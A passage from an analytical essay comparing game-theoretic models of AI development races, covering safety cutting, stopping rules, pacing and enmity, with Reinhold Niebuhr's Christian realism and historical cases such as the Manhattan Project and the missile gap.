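In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is riskier for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on the other conditions. At an enmity of 0.5, a leader who knows it is half a point ahead can be completely safe, and two teams are at least that far apart a quarter of the time, so making capabilities public reduces the risk. But if capability matters twice as much (*μ* = 2) and enmity is 1, the risk is 33 per cent when two teams know only their own capability and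 42 per cent when they know both. When capabilities are private, only a weak team takes big risks, and it wins only if all the others are weak too. When capabilities are public, the risk is high whenever the top two teams are close.

These results depend on the highest score always winning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so that a small lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. It calls a race decisive if small leads matter a lot. When luck largely decides a race, states gain little by cutting safety, so they cut less. Luck has the biggest effect on close rivals who know each other's capabilities, since they were cutting the most. As a result, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. It is still safest if states know nothing about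 anyone's capabilities, including their own, but real labs can't unlearn what they know. Whether they should know more about each other depends on how much a small lead improves the chance of winning.

Adding teams also usually makes a race more dangerous, as the table shows. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about the safety of an AI it will probably never build, while cutting safety improves its chances as much as before. If capabilities are public, extra teams matter because they narrow the gap between the two most capable teams. With five teams and *μ* = 1, that gap averages only 1/6. Armstrong and colleagues found one exception, which occurs when capabilities are private and matter a lot. Adding teams then makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

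### When a firm stops

The teams in this model choose their safety once, so they cannot grow more careful as the danger increases or react when a rival slows down. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study firms that can do both. Two firms advance their technology at the same speed until they choose to stop, and they cannot restart afterward. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them. Development also creates a hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes at a given moment if it has not struck already. The hazard depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and may rise as it advances. A disaster would end both firms' profits forever, but there is no further risk once both have stopped.

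A firm considering another year of work compares how much the work would permanently raise its profits with the chance that it would destroy them. A 5 per cent gain is worth a 3 per cent chance of destruction, but not a 6 per cent chance. The firm's patience does not affect this comparison, because the gain and the loss apply to the same stream of future profits.

Invented numbers can illustrate Fudenberg and Koh's stopping rules. Suppose a year of a firm's own progress raises its profits by 5 per cent and a year of its rival's progress lowers them by 4 per cent. When both advance, each firm's profits grow by about 1 per cent a year. The firms would therefore stop when the hazard reached 1 per cent a year if they could decide jointly, but as rivals they continue until it reaches 5 per cent.

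The table shows roughly how one more year changes firm A's expected future profits at two hazard levels, one between these points and one beyond them, assuming both firms stop afterwards.

| | Hazard of 3% | Hazard of 6% |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms continue | −2% | −5% |
| A stops, B continues | −7% | −10% |
| A continues, B stops | +2% | −1% |
| Both firms stop | 0 | 0 |

At a hazard of 3 per cent, continuing is better for A whatever B does. The game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both firms continue and lose about 2 per cent a year in expectation. At 6 per cent, A prefers to stop if B stops and to continue if B continues, which makes it an assurance game. So the two games from the payoff tables can be stages of one race, which changes from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game as the hazard rises.

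An assurance game can still end badly, but not if firms see each other's decisions immediately. Once the hazard passes 5 per cent, a firm left racing alone would want to stop too. Both firms know this, so either can end the race by stopping, and neither has a reason to race past that point.

Stopping when the hazard reaches 5 per cent a year, rather than 1 per cent, can greatly increase the chance of disaster. If the hazard starts at 0.5 per cent a year and doubles every year, firms that decided together would stop after one year, with a 0.7 per cent chance of disaster by then. Rivals would stop after three years and four months, with a 6.3 per cent chance.

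### Racing as if mistaken

Fudenberg and Koh describe how far rivals go by comparing them with an imaginary firm that always believes its rival's technology is about to stand still. The firm expects to keep the whole 5 per cent from another year's work, because a rival that stands still takes none of it away. The rival then advances and the firm gains only 1 per cent, but it makes the same mistake again. It stops only when the hazard outweighs even the gain it wrongly expects.

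Fudenberg and Koh prove that if firms see each other's decisions immediately, and each knows that the other is rational, they never go further than this mistaken firm would. They also prove a lower limit, which is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. In the example both limits are at a hazard of 5 per cent, so the rivals go exactly as far as the mistaken firm. In other cases the limits differ slightly. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, where firms use better technology to cut their production costs, the race ends between technology levels 0.511 and 0.588.

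The mistaken firm ignores the loss from its rival's progress because it doesn't foresee it. The real rivals in the model each know that the other will continue, but each will lose 4 per cent from the other's progress whether or not it continues itself, so that loss doesn't affect its decision.

This matters for the comparison with Niebuhr, although Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss him. The labs' conduct would be the same whether or not they were fooling themselves about their competition, so how far they had gone would not be evidence of self-deception. That evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as their private forecasts about each other. Correcting the mistake would not help either. At a hazard of 3 per cent, the mistaken firm would still do better by continuing if it were convinced that its rival would continue.

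### Seeing and trusting a rival

The race ends at 5 per cent only if firms learn quickly that a rival has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that learn this after a random delay. During the delay, the firm that stopped loses ground and still faces the danger the other creates. If firms learn slowly enough, there is an equilibrium in which both race forever and disaster is certain, although there are also equilibria in which they stop.

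How slow the news has to be depends on the profits and risk assumed. In one illustration, taking the model's unit of time as a year, a year of progress raises a firm's own profits by about 65 per cent and cuts its rival's by about 22 per cent, and the chance of surviving a year of racing is only 37 per cent. Racing forever is then an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to reach the rival. The threshold is this high because a firm will accept a long wait for its rival to notice when the alternative is almost certain ruin.

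Distrust is harder to overcome. A firm may think its rival could be what game theorists call a crazy type, which here means one that never stops. If the firm has too little trust in its rival's rationality, every equilibrium ends in disaster, even when both firms are rational. With moderate trust, the firms may stop together or race forever. With high trust, a firm is willing to stop first if it has to, and the chance that two rational firms race forever falls quickly as trust increases.

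When firms distrust each other, a modest improvement in monitoring could do harm, although a large one would help. With the same illustrative numbers, suppose each firm gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being rational. If news of the rival's actions takes longer than about 2.3 years on average, both firms stopping at once is an equilibrium, because waiting to see what the other does is too risky. If it takes between about seven months and 2.3 years, waiting for confirmation becomes attractive, both firms wait, and every equilibrium ends in disaster. If news arrives even faster, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rational rival will soon follow.

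The crazy type, a firm that never stops, resembles a rival driven by Niebuhr's will to power, which remains unsatisfied regardless of success or danger. If the comparison holds, the model suggests that Niebuhr's account could matter even if it is false, because two purely calculating labs could still race to disaster if each believed the other was driven by pride. This is an inference, since Fudenberg and Koh do not say why a firm might never stop.

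### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

A firm in *Racing to Ruin* can only continue or stop for good. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh let two firms choose any speed from zero to a maximum and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a constant speed, slower than the maximum. There is no danger while the leading firm's technology is no further along than safety research. Once the technology gets ahead, there is a hazard, which may grow with the gap. If the firms pause, the hazard persists until safety research catches up. The firms can therefore race or practice pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability development so that safety research can keep up.

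The same invented numbers can show what happens. Suppose that a year of progress at full speed raises a firm's profits by 5 per cent and lowers its rival's by 4 per cent, and that safety advances at half the maximum speed. Suppose also that the hazard is constant whenever technology is ahead of safety. Two firms that start level with each other and with safety have these possibilities:

| Hazard when ahead of safety | Equilibria |
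|---|---|
| Below 0.5% a year | Racing only |
| Between 0.5% and 2.5% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 2.5% | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

The boundaries depend on what a firm loses by halving its speed. If both firms slow down, each loses half of the 1 per cent by which its profits would have grown, or 0.5 per cent. If the hazard is below 0.5 per cent, slowing down is not worthwhile even when the rival does the same. A firm that slows down alone loses half of the 5 per cent from its own progress, or 2.5 per cent. If the hazard is above 2.5 per cent, a firm in the lead would rather slow down for a while than keep racing, even against a rival that never slows, because there is no danger until the rival catches up.

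Between the boundaries, both firms would prefer pacing, but each needs the other to slow down too. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets a payoff of 0.3396, compared with 0.3448 if it had raced from the start. The loss is only about 1.5 per cent, but it is enough for a profit-maximizing firm to reject the slowdown.

Pacing in this model requires the leader to wait for its competitor. If the leader stays ahead, the follower races to close the gap, and the two pace together only once they are level. A leader may refuse to wait if technology is already far ahead of safety, because the wait would be long and dangerous and the leader would have to give up growth. So the same two firms, with no change in their attitude to profit and risk, may pace if they start early and race if they start late. Patience and faster safety research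 both make pacing easier to sustain. But under one form of hazard that Fudenberg and Koh examine, racing remains a possible equilibrium even when safety research can advance almost as fast as the technology.

They also study what happens if labs hide their best models before releasing them, which lets a lab that secretly speeds up build a lead before its rival responds. When the hazard is low, no degree of openness will sustain pacing, and when it is high, pacing survives any delay. In between, pacing survives only if the delay is short enough. The limit rises with the hazard, because greater danger makes cheating less tempting and so reduces how much the labs need to see of each other's work. With the numbers above and a discount rate of 5 per cent, their formula gives a limit of about 13 months at a hazard of 0.6 per cent and 14 years at a hazard of 1.5 per cent.

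### Does a worse disaster slow the race?

In both of Fudenberg and Koh's main models, a higher hazard encourages restraint. Tan (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In Tan's model, two players can each deploy a powerful AI at a cost *I*. The AI works with probability *π*, in which case the first player to deploy gets its full value *V*. If it fails, both players lose *D*.

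Suppose, again with invented numbers, that *I* = 1, *V* = 4, *π* = 0.5 and *D* = 10. A player who deploys can expect 2 from success, −5 from disaster and −1 from the cost, for a total of −4. A player who lets the other deploy expects −5. Deploying is better by one point, even though it brings an expected loss. If *D* rises to 100, the totals become −49 and −50, and the difference is still one point because the expected loss from disaster is the same whichever player deploys.

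This calculation assumes that if one player waits, the other will deploy. If neither deployed, both would get 0. Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way. In a contrasting model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the disaster is large enough. Tan therefore disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh about whether a lab that holds back will change what its rival does. If holding back would change the rival's choice, a more frightening disaster is a reason to do it, but otherwise the lab can only choose who causes the disaster.

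*Racing to Ruin* includes a case where a greater hazard prolongs the race. Fudenberg and Koh consider a technology that remains dangerous after everyone has stopped developing it, so stopping protects a firm only from additional risk. Suppose the discount rate is 5 per cent, and another year of progress would raise profits by 5 per cent and permanently add half a percentage point to the yearly hazard. If the existing hazard is 2 per cent, the extra danger would reduce the value of the firm's future by about 7 per cent, so the firm stops. If the existing hazard is 8 per cent, the firm already expects a short future, and the extra danger would reduce that value by only about 4 per cent, so it continues. Fudenberg and Koh call this a "nothing left to lose" effect.

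Tan also considers players who each believe that their own AI would be safer than their rival's. If a player thinks its own chance of success is 0.6 and its rival's is 0.5, it sees an additional benefit of 0.1 × *D* in deploying first, which Tan calls the saviour premium. This premium grows with *D*, so the people who fear the disaster most have the strongest reason to race. Similarly, the founders of the imaginary lab Tiller entered the race because they feared a careless rival. Tan works out what follows when both players hold this belief, and Niebuhr offers a reason why both might hold it even though they can't both be right.

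### Four predictions that Niebuhr does not make

Niebuhr's theory is mainly about what happens inside people and groups, so it gives little guidance on how changing circumstances will affect a race. The incentive models predict how a race will change with the number of rivals, what they know, how close they are and how great the hazard is.

Adding rivals should usually increase the danger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) assumes that three labs run a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe, and calculates that the risk would be 53 per cent with two labs and 81 per cent with four. In Gan's model, each lab considers only its own share of the risk, which shrinks as labs join, and has more competitors from which to win the prize. Every lab therefore races harder, provided that the total risk at a given speed is the same for any number of labs. If each new lab instead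 adds a fixed amount of risk, individual labs may slow down, although the total risk still rises in Gan's calculations. A merger of two labs should therefore change how the remaining labs behave. Niebuhr gives no reason to expect that, since the people in those labs would be as anxious and proud as before.

News about rivals should also change how careful labs are. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to cut safety when they learn that they are close, and to compete less when they learn that they are far apart. Their example of a close race is the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957. President Eisenhower made speed a priority for the American satellite program only after that launch, and the United States launched a satellite four months later. This fits their model, though wounded national pride would explain it equally well. Better evidence for the incentive account would be a lab that learned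 its competitors were two years behind and responded by testing more, because Niebuhr expected people to find new reasons for striving when an old threat disappears.

A wide gap between competitors should make the leader more careful, at least if enmity is moderate. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a leader uses a bigger lead to buy more safety, whereas Tiller used its six-month lead to try to extend it. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the same research found a bigger gap more dangerous when enmity is high. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also reports that participants in a laboratory race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind. A fair test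 would therefore have to measure enmity as well as the gap.

The level of hazard should matter, but the models disagree about how. Fudenberg and Koh's main models suggest that labs would show more restraint after an accident that convinced everyone AI was more dangerous than they had thought, provided that the labs could see and trust each other. Tan predicts that even a serious accident will not deter a winner-takes-all race. If labs carried on after such an accident, that would therefore not show that Niebuhr was right, because at least one incentive model predicts the same thing. Gan predicts that labs will respond to better safety research by speeding up. If safety research becomes 25 per cent more productive, the risk at the labs' original speed falls from 75 to 63 per cent, but their extra speed raises it to 66 per cent, which cancels a quarter of the improvement. The view that labs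 race out of pride gives no particular reason to expect this.

### What the models take as given

The modeler supplies the goals behind all these predictions. Fudenberg and Koh's firms care only about profit, so disaster matters to them only because it would end their profits. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Like the payoff table, the models treat each lab as a single decision-maker, so they cannot show whether groups are more selfish than their members.

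Enmity, *e*, is another input to the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects could lower it, but they do not model where it comes from. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and no information, raising *e* from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 0 to 50 per cent. Suppose the members of each team, as individuals, would feel an enmity of 0.5 toward the other team's members, and that acting as a group raises this to 1. All of the danger would then come from collective egoism, even though the teams reached their equilibrium by calculation. Nobody has shown that groups raise enmity by that much, or that real races resemble this case, but Niebuhr's explanation could fit within the incentive model.

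The last important input is what the players believe about the danger and about each other. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how, in the late 1950s, the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. When the United States discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The model can explain why a state that thought it was behind would hurry. It does not explain why the build-up continued after 1961, or why the Air Force believed the Soviet Union was ahead, though Soviet boasting certainly contributed to that belief.

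Beliefs about the hazard also matter. In the example from *Racing to Ruin*, rivals stopped at a hazard of 5 per cent, after running a 6.3 per cent chance of disaster. If both believed the hazard was half its true level, they would continue for another year, until it reached 10 per cent, and their chance of disaster would double to about 13 per cent. Rivalry does more damage than the false belief in this example, since it had already raised the chance from 0.7 to 6.3 per cent. The false belief would do more damage than rivalry if the firms underestimated the hazard by a factor of ten.

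## Does the fault lie in the racers or in their situation?

Scholars of war argued over this question long before anyone asked it about AI. According to E-International Relations, Niebuhr and the political scientist Hans Morgenthau both placed the root of conflict inside people, Niebuhr in original sin and Morgenthau in a lust for domination. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Kenneth Waltz objected that neither cause could explain why wars happen when they do, and his objection applies just as well to AI races.

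### A cause that is always there

Human nature was the same in 1910, when Europe's great powers were at peace, as in 1914, when they went to war. If it caused the war, Waltz wrote, "by the same token it was the cause of peace in 1910". Something that never changes cannot by itself explain why war breaks out at some times and not others. People who work for drug companies are presumably as proud and anxious as people who work for AI labs. The rules seem to explain why their employers behave differently, since drug companies cannot legally sell a medicine without years of trials.

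Waltz looked for the difference in the structure of international politics, where no authority above states protects them. But there was no world government in 1910 either, so his objection applies to his own explanation too. He saw this, and in the 1959 book he treated the lack of a higher authority as a permissive cause, which allows wars to happen without starting any particular one. He attributed the immediate causes to people and governments.

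Waltz first dismissed the actors as an explanation because they stay the same while outcomes vary. Twenty years later, in *Theory of International Politics*, he dismissed them because they vary while the outcome, recurring war, stays the same. Rolf (2025), in *What's wrong with these pictures*, calls this a fatal contradiction. The two arguments are compatible if the first is about what all people share and the second is about the differences between particular leaders and states. Even then, neither counts against a theory that combines a constant disposition with changing circumstances, as Niebuhr's does.

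The race models mostly avoid this problem because they rely on more than the lack of a higher authority. They vary the number of rivals, the gap between them and the hazard, and they predict different conduct in each case. Waltz's objection therefore helps the incentive account mainly because Christian realists would need an equally specific account to answer it.

### What pride could add

A Christian realist can reply that pride and fear may be necessary for conflict even if they are always present. Every house contains oxygen, so oxygen doesn't explain why one house burned down at a particular time, but the dropped match would not have started a fire without it. On this view, structure explains when conflict breaks out, while pride and fear explain why people are so ready for it and why it returns after each settlement.

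That reply is not enough as it stands, because a game theorist could say that any actors with clashing goals would do the same, proud or not. The Christian realist needs to show that pride changes how actors behave in the same situation, and the most promising place to look is how they interpret each other.

Some invented numbers show how large the difference could be. A government thinks its neighbor is 70 per cent likely to be peaceful, and then sees it arming. An aggressive neighbor would certainly arm. A peaceful one would arm only if frightened, and the government puts the chance of that at 60 per cent. Of 100 such neighbors, 42 would be peaceful and arming and 30 would be aggressive and arming, so a neighbor that arms is still 58 per cent likely to be peaceful.

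Now suppose the government is so sure of its own goodness that it can hardly imagine anyone fearing it, and it puts the chance that a peaceful neighbor would arm at only 10 per cent. Then 7 of the 100 are peaceful and arming, against the same 30 aggressors. The chance that this neighbor is peaceful drops to 19 per cent, even though it has done the same thing in both cases. This government will probably arm in response, which will frighten the neighbor further, and the government will feel that events have proved it right.

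This calculation follows from what Niebuhr called moral pride, though he did not do it himself. It makes the Christian realist reply testable, since it predicts that governments or labs with a high opinion of themselves will judge a rival more harshly than outsiders do from the same evidence.

### Two frightened governments

Christian realists disagreed about how much wickedness is needed to explain conflict. In an essay on the tragic element in international conflict, included in *History and Human Relations* (1951), the Cambridge historian and Methodist lay preacher Herbert Butterfield described two governments that both badly want to avoid a war. Each knows that it means no harm and finds it hard to believe that the other could doubt this. Neither can see into the other's mind, so no promise is quite enough. Butterfield thought that the greatest war in history could begin this way, without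 any great criminal to start it.

In the assurance game with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a player holds back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Suppose a government is 70 per cent sure that its rival is peaceful, and 70 per cent sure that a peaceful rival would trust it enough to hold back. The chance that the rival holds back is then 49 per cent (0.7 × 0.7), so the government arms, although it thinks the rival is probably peaceful and probably trusting. If inspections raised either figure to 80 per cent, that chance would rise to 56 per cent and the government could hold back.

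Butterfield and Niebuhr could both recognize a government that cannot imagine anyone fearing it. Niebuhr would have called its mistake pride, while Butterfield treated it more as an ordinary limit of the imagination, although he too believed that everyone is sinful. People who had merely failed to imagine their rival's fear would probably be glad to learn of it, whereas proud people would be more likely to resist the news or find some other reason to carry on.

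The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. He said it did not matter here whether people are peaceful or domineering by nature. Niebuhr had described much the same process, but he thought human nature did matter.

In a 1996 article, Michael Spirtas divided realists into an "evil" school, which traces conflict to human nature, and a "tragedy" school, which traces it to circumstances that can trap even decent people. Niebuhr fits the first and Herz the second, while Butterfield combined a Christian view of sin with a tragic explanation of war. The distinction matters in practice because people will want to contain a rival they think is driven by a lust for power but reassure one they think is frightened.

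Niebuhr tried to keep both possibilities in view. Erwin recounts in *The Theological Vision of Reinhold Niebuhr's The Irony of American History* that in 1942 he urged Americans to be "in the battle and above it", defending their cause while admitting their own nation's sins and the humanity they shared with a terrible enemy. Niebuhr later warned that the United States might take on the characteristics it most objected to in the Soviet Union. But he did not conclude that the two sides were equally dangerous, and he would hardly have blamed the war against Hitler on mutual fear and misunderstanding.

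### The German bomb that never came

A race in which there turns out to be no rival is a natural test of whether the fault lies in the racers or in their situation. Racers driven by their situation should slow down when they learn this, unless something else about their situation gives them a reason to continue, while racers driven by pride or the will to power should continue anyway.

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely out of fear of Germany, whose scientists had discovered nuclear fission in 1938. In June 1942 Hitler decided against an all-out effort. His armaments chief and physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the raw materials and workers were needed elsewhere. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022) still judges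 that American scientists were right to press for a bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. The decision to start is therefore poor evidence of pride.

British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, according to FAS (1994), the newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists. They made little effort to alert their American colleagues, who did not accept what they were told. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, sent an intelligence mission called Alsos to Europe to find out more. By November 1944 the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, had concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*.

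The project did not slow down. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first bomb test took place on July 16, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. CERN Courier calls it remarkable that so few people at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, questioned whether to continue, since they knew that Germany was losing and that Japan could not build a bomb. Many of them had begun to fear a postwar nuclear arms race instead. Niebuhr's theory predicts that one fear will replace another in this way.

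But the United States was still fighting Japan, and a weapon that might end that war was valuable whatever Germany was doing. *always the target*, from the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research (IEER), points to fragmentary evidence that senior planners already assumed in May 1943 that they would probably use the bomb first against Japanese forces. If so, they did not choose Japan as a target to save a project that had lost its purpose. The news from Alsos removed the scientists' reason for building the bomb, but not the planners', because the planners had not been thinking about Germany, or not only about Germany.

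Groves may have had another reason. In March 1944 he said over dinner at Los Alamos that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, according to the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who was there and described the evening decades later in *Rotblat Account*. If Groves meant it, his goal did not depend on Germany, and his persistence after November 1944 is not evidence that he had found a new excuse.

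Officials also had financial and political reasons to finish the project. A strictly rational planner ignores money already spent and compares the remaining cost with the benefits. A project with benefits worth 6 is not worth starting at a cost of 10, but once 8 has been spent, it is worth spending the last 2. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who directed war mobilization, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project produced nothing. An official who keeps a project going to avoid such an investigation is responding to an incentive, but hardly one that reflects the national interest.

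### The physicist who left

Rotblat can be compared more closely with people who chose differently, because he worked in the same laboratory as they did. He was a Polish member of the British team who had joined to deter Hitler from using a German bomb. Groves's remark shocked him, but he stayed for another eight or nine months. When he learned toward the end of 1944 that the Germans had given up their project, he asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

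Rotblat later asked other scientists who had been worried about Germany why they stayed. He reports that the most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared that leaving would damage their careers. He added that these scientists were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

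The worry about careers fits the incentive explanation on a small scale. A physicist who left alone would bear all the consequences, and the bomb would arrive at much the same time. Curiosity is harder to explain. A game theorist can add it to the payoffs, and Niebuhr might have traced it to the creative side of anxiety, but neither account would have predicted that it would be the most common answer. The war with Japan was both a good reason to continue and a convenient one, and Rotblat's report gives no way to tell whether the physicists accepted it because it was good or because it was convenient.

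Groves apparently thought that the German threat still mattered to his staff. In a comment on a historical essay, Wellerstein (2012), *The "Doubts" of General Groves (1946)*, his biographer Stan Norris wrote that Groves became convinced around the beginning of December 1944 that the Germans had failed, and tried to restrict the news to keep the scientists working. He would have had little reason to do this if he had expected them to continue anyway. Security officials also forbade Rotblat to tell colleagues why he was leaving. Niebuhr would have seen a group protecting itself against its dissenters, while a game theorist would notice that the ban kept other doubters from learning that they were not alone.

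Conscience may not have been Rotblat's only reason for leaving the project. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argues he was partly pushed out. French scientists on the project wanted to go home and see their former chief, a known Communist, which caused a dispute between Groves and the British. James Chadwick, who led the British team, could simplify matters by removing everyone who was not British, and Rotblat had refused to give up his Polish citizenship. His wife was also trapped in Poland. Rotblat himself had warned readers that he was leaving out personal matters and that they were not unimportant. If Brown is right, Rotblat's situation differed from that of most of his colleagues, so his departure is weaker evidence that character made the difference.

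### The missiles that were not there

The "missile gap" of 1957–61 was another race against a rival much weaker than it seemed. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik in October. In November a committee advising President Eisenhower warned of a coming Soviet lead. By the summer of 1958 secret American estimates predicted several hundred Soviet missiles by 1961 at the latest and thousands later in the decade. Americans feared that so many missiles could destroy most of their bombers on the ground and leave the country unable to retaliate.

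The Soviet leaders had decided in 1958 not to build their first long-range missile in large numbers, although Nikita Khrushchev boasted of turning missiles out like sausages. American satellites began returning photographs in August 1960, and in 1961 intelligence analysts concluded that the Soviets had just four of the missiles, all at one site. A Pentagon official publicly announced American superiority on October 21.

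People in the American government had read the earlier evidence differently. The Army and the Navy doubted the gap, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes, but officials sidelined their objections. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, made the most alarming estimates. This pattern suggests that interests influenced judgment, as both accounts predict. But some of the alarm was sincere. Daniel Ellsberg was then a young analyst at RAND, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. He recalled in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that he and a colleague stayed out of RAND's generous pension plan because they did not expect to live long enough to collect.

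The continued build-up after the gap had disappeared is harder to explain. The United States was already far ahead in 1961, and over the next six years it increased its number of long-range missiles about twenty-six-fold. A country that only wanted to avoid falling behind could have slowed down. But if the will to power grows with every success, as Niebuhr thought, there was no reason to expect the United States to do so.

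The government also had ordinary reasons to continue. It had already ordered many of the missiles, it faced crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, and the Soviet Union could still have built more. Domestic politics mattered too, because John F. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on closing the gap. In *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), the journalist David Halberstam describes White House advisers arguing that 450 missiles would serve as well as the 950 that Defense Secretary Robert McNamara requested. McNamara agreed, but told Kennedy that 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being murdered. On this account, McNamara built the extra missiles because of what other Americans would do to him if he did not, even though he was not deceived about the Soviets and did not want more missiles himself.

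Later events also count against an unlimited appetite for weapons. In 1967 the United States stopped at 1,054 long-range land-based missiles, and it kept to that number after the Soviet Union passed it a few years later. But it then began putting several warheads on each missile, so the competition changed form.

Pride may have had more influence on what the two countries did in space. *The Dynamics of Prestige Races* argues that political scientists often mistake the Space Race for an extension of the military competition, and that states racing for prestige invest in different things and at different times from states racing for security. A Moon landing could bring more prestige than a missile in an underground silo because everyone could watch it. Kennedy proposed the landing in May 1961, the same year his government learned that it was ahead in missiles. Whether an AI lab spends its money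 on public firsts or on capabilities it keeps to itself may similarly indicate whether it is racing for prestige.

### Why the cases do not settle it

Neither case is one in which the threat disappeared while everything else stayed the same. The war with Japan, the Soviet Union, unfinished factories and hostile congressmen all gave the Americans reasons to continue, and any one of them might have been enough. Pride could have been present throughout without changing the outcome. The cases therefore don't meet the condition for Niebuhr's first prediction, that the prize must shrink along with the threat.

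They are also unusual cases, which people remember because the race continued. The rivals who held back matter as much. Few governments have been prouder than Hitler's, and it gave up the bomb because the work would take too long and cost too much. The Soviet Union also held back on its first missiles, while its leader was publicly boasting about them. Both decisions fit the incentive account well. A Christian realist could reply, correctly, that the ambition went into other weapons, but then pride does not explain which races happen.

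A different kind of case supports Butterfield. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and later destroyed its stock. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning them and then built the largest biological weapons program in history, partly because its leaders assumed that the Americans were cheating. The United States really had left the race but had no way to prove it. Fear, ambition and the value of a secret advantage could each explain what the Soviets did, and better inspections would have removed only the fear.

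Together, the cases weaken a simple version of each account. The missile gap shows that racers do not respond only to their actual situation, since the Americans spent four years responding to a Soviet lead that did not exist. Pride does not always keep racers going either, since some very proud ones stopped.

### Can a race create its own enemies?

The incentive models assume that enmity, meaning how much a team loses when a rival succeeds, is set before the race begins. If racing itself raises enmity, the racers help create the situation that later constrains them, and asking which of the two is at fault becomes less useful.

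A race can even help create the rival. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after the Americans, and its spies had taken much of what it needed from the Manhattan Project. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists points out that without the American effort, there would have been no secrets to steal, and the Soviets could not have built a bomb so quickly. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that the same could happen with superintelligence, because perfect security is impossible and research stolen from an American project could speed up the foreign projects it was supposed to beat.

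Describing AI development as a race may have similar effects. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished the risks of this rhetoric from those of an actual race, and asked how to describe the technology in ways that encouraged cooperation. They acknowledged that the rhetoric reflected real developments, including competition for scarce researchers and China's announced ambition to lead the world in AI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) warned that the perception of a race could prompt every country to rush out unsafe systems, and called this a greater danger than falling behind.

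A small extension of the model in *Racing to the Precipice* shows when such a process would take off. At an enmity of 0.5, two teams with *μ* = 1 that know neither their own capability nor each other's both choose complete safety. Suppose they race repeatedly, and after each round each team sets its enmity at 0.5 plus 0.8 times its rival's shortfall from complete safety. If nothing disturbs them, they stay safe. But if an alarming speech raises enmity on both sides to 0.55, each team cuts its safety to 0.91. Enmity then rises to 0.57 and keeps climbing until it settles at 0.8, where each team's safety is 0.625 and the chance of disaster is 37.5 per cent.

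If the teams react half as strongly, with a multiplier of 0.4, enmity drifts back to 0.5 after the same speech. The tipping point is a multiplier of 0.5. These figures are invented, and the original model has only one round, but they show that a single scare can have a large effect or almost none, depending on how strongly each side reacts to the other's haste. Pride, as Niebuhr describes it, would raise the multiplier, and so would a reasonable inference that a reckless rival is dangerous to live with.

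Later writers have found plenty of rhetoric about an AI race, and several think it serves the people who use it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI firms in the United States and China use talk of an arms race to resist regulation, on the grounds that any rule might slow their own country's developers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an argument that the story of a US–China race for dominance began as a fiction, that many of its promoters stand to gain from it, and that the real race is mostly between American companies. *Yellow Techno-Peril* traces anti-Chinese racial themes in the same rhetoric. Such themes could raise enmity even if China did nothing differently, because they make a Chinese success seem worse in itself.

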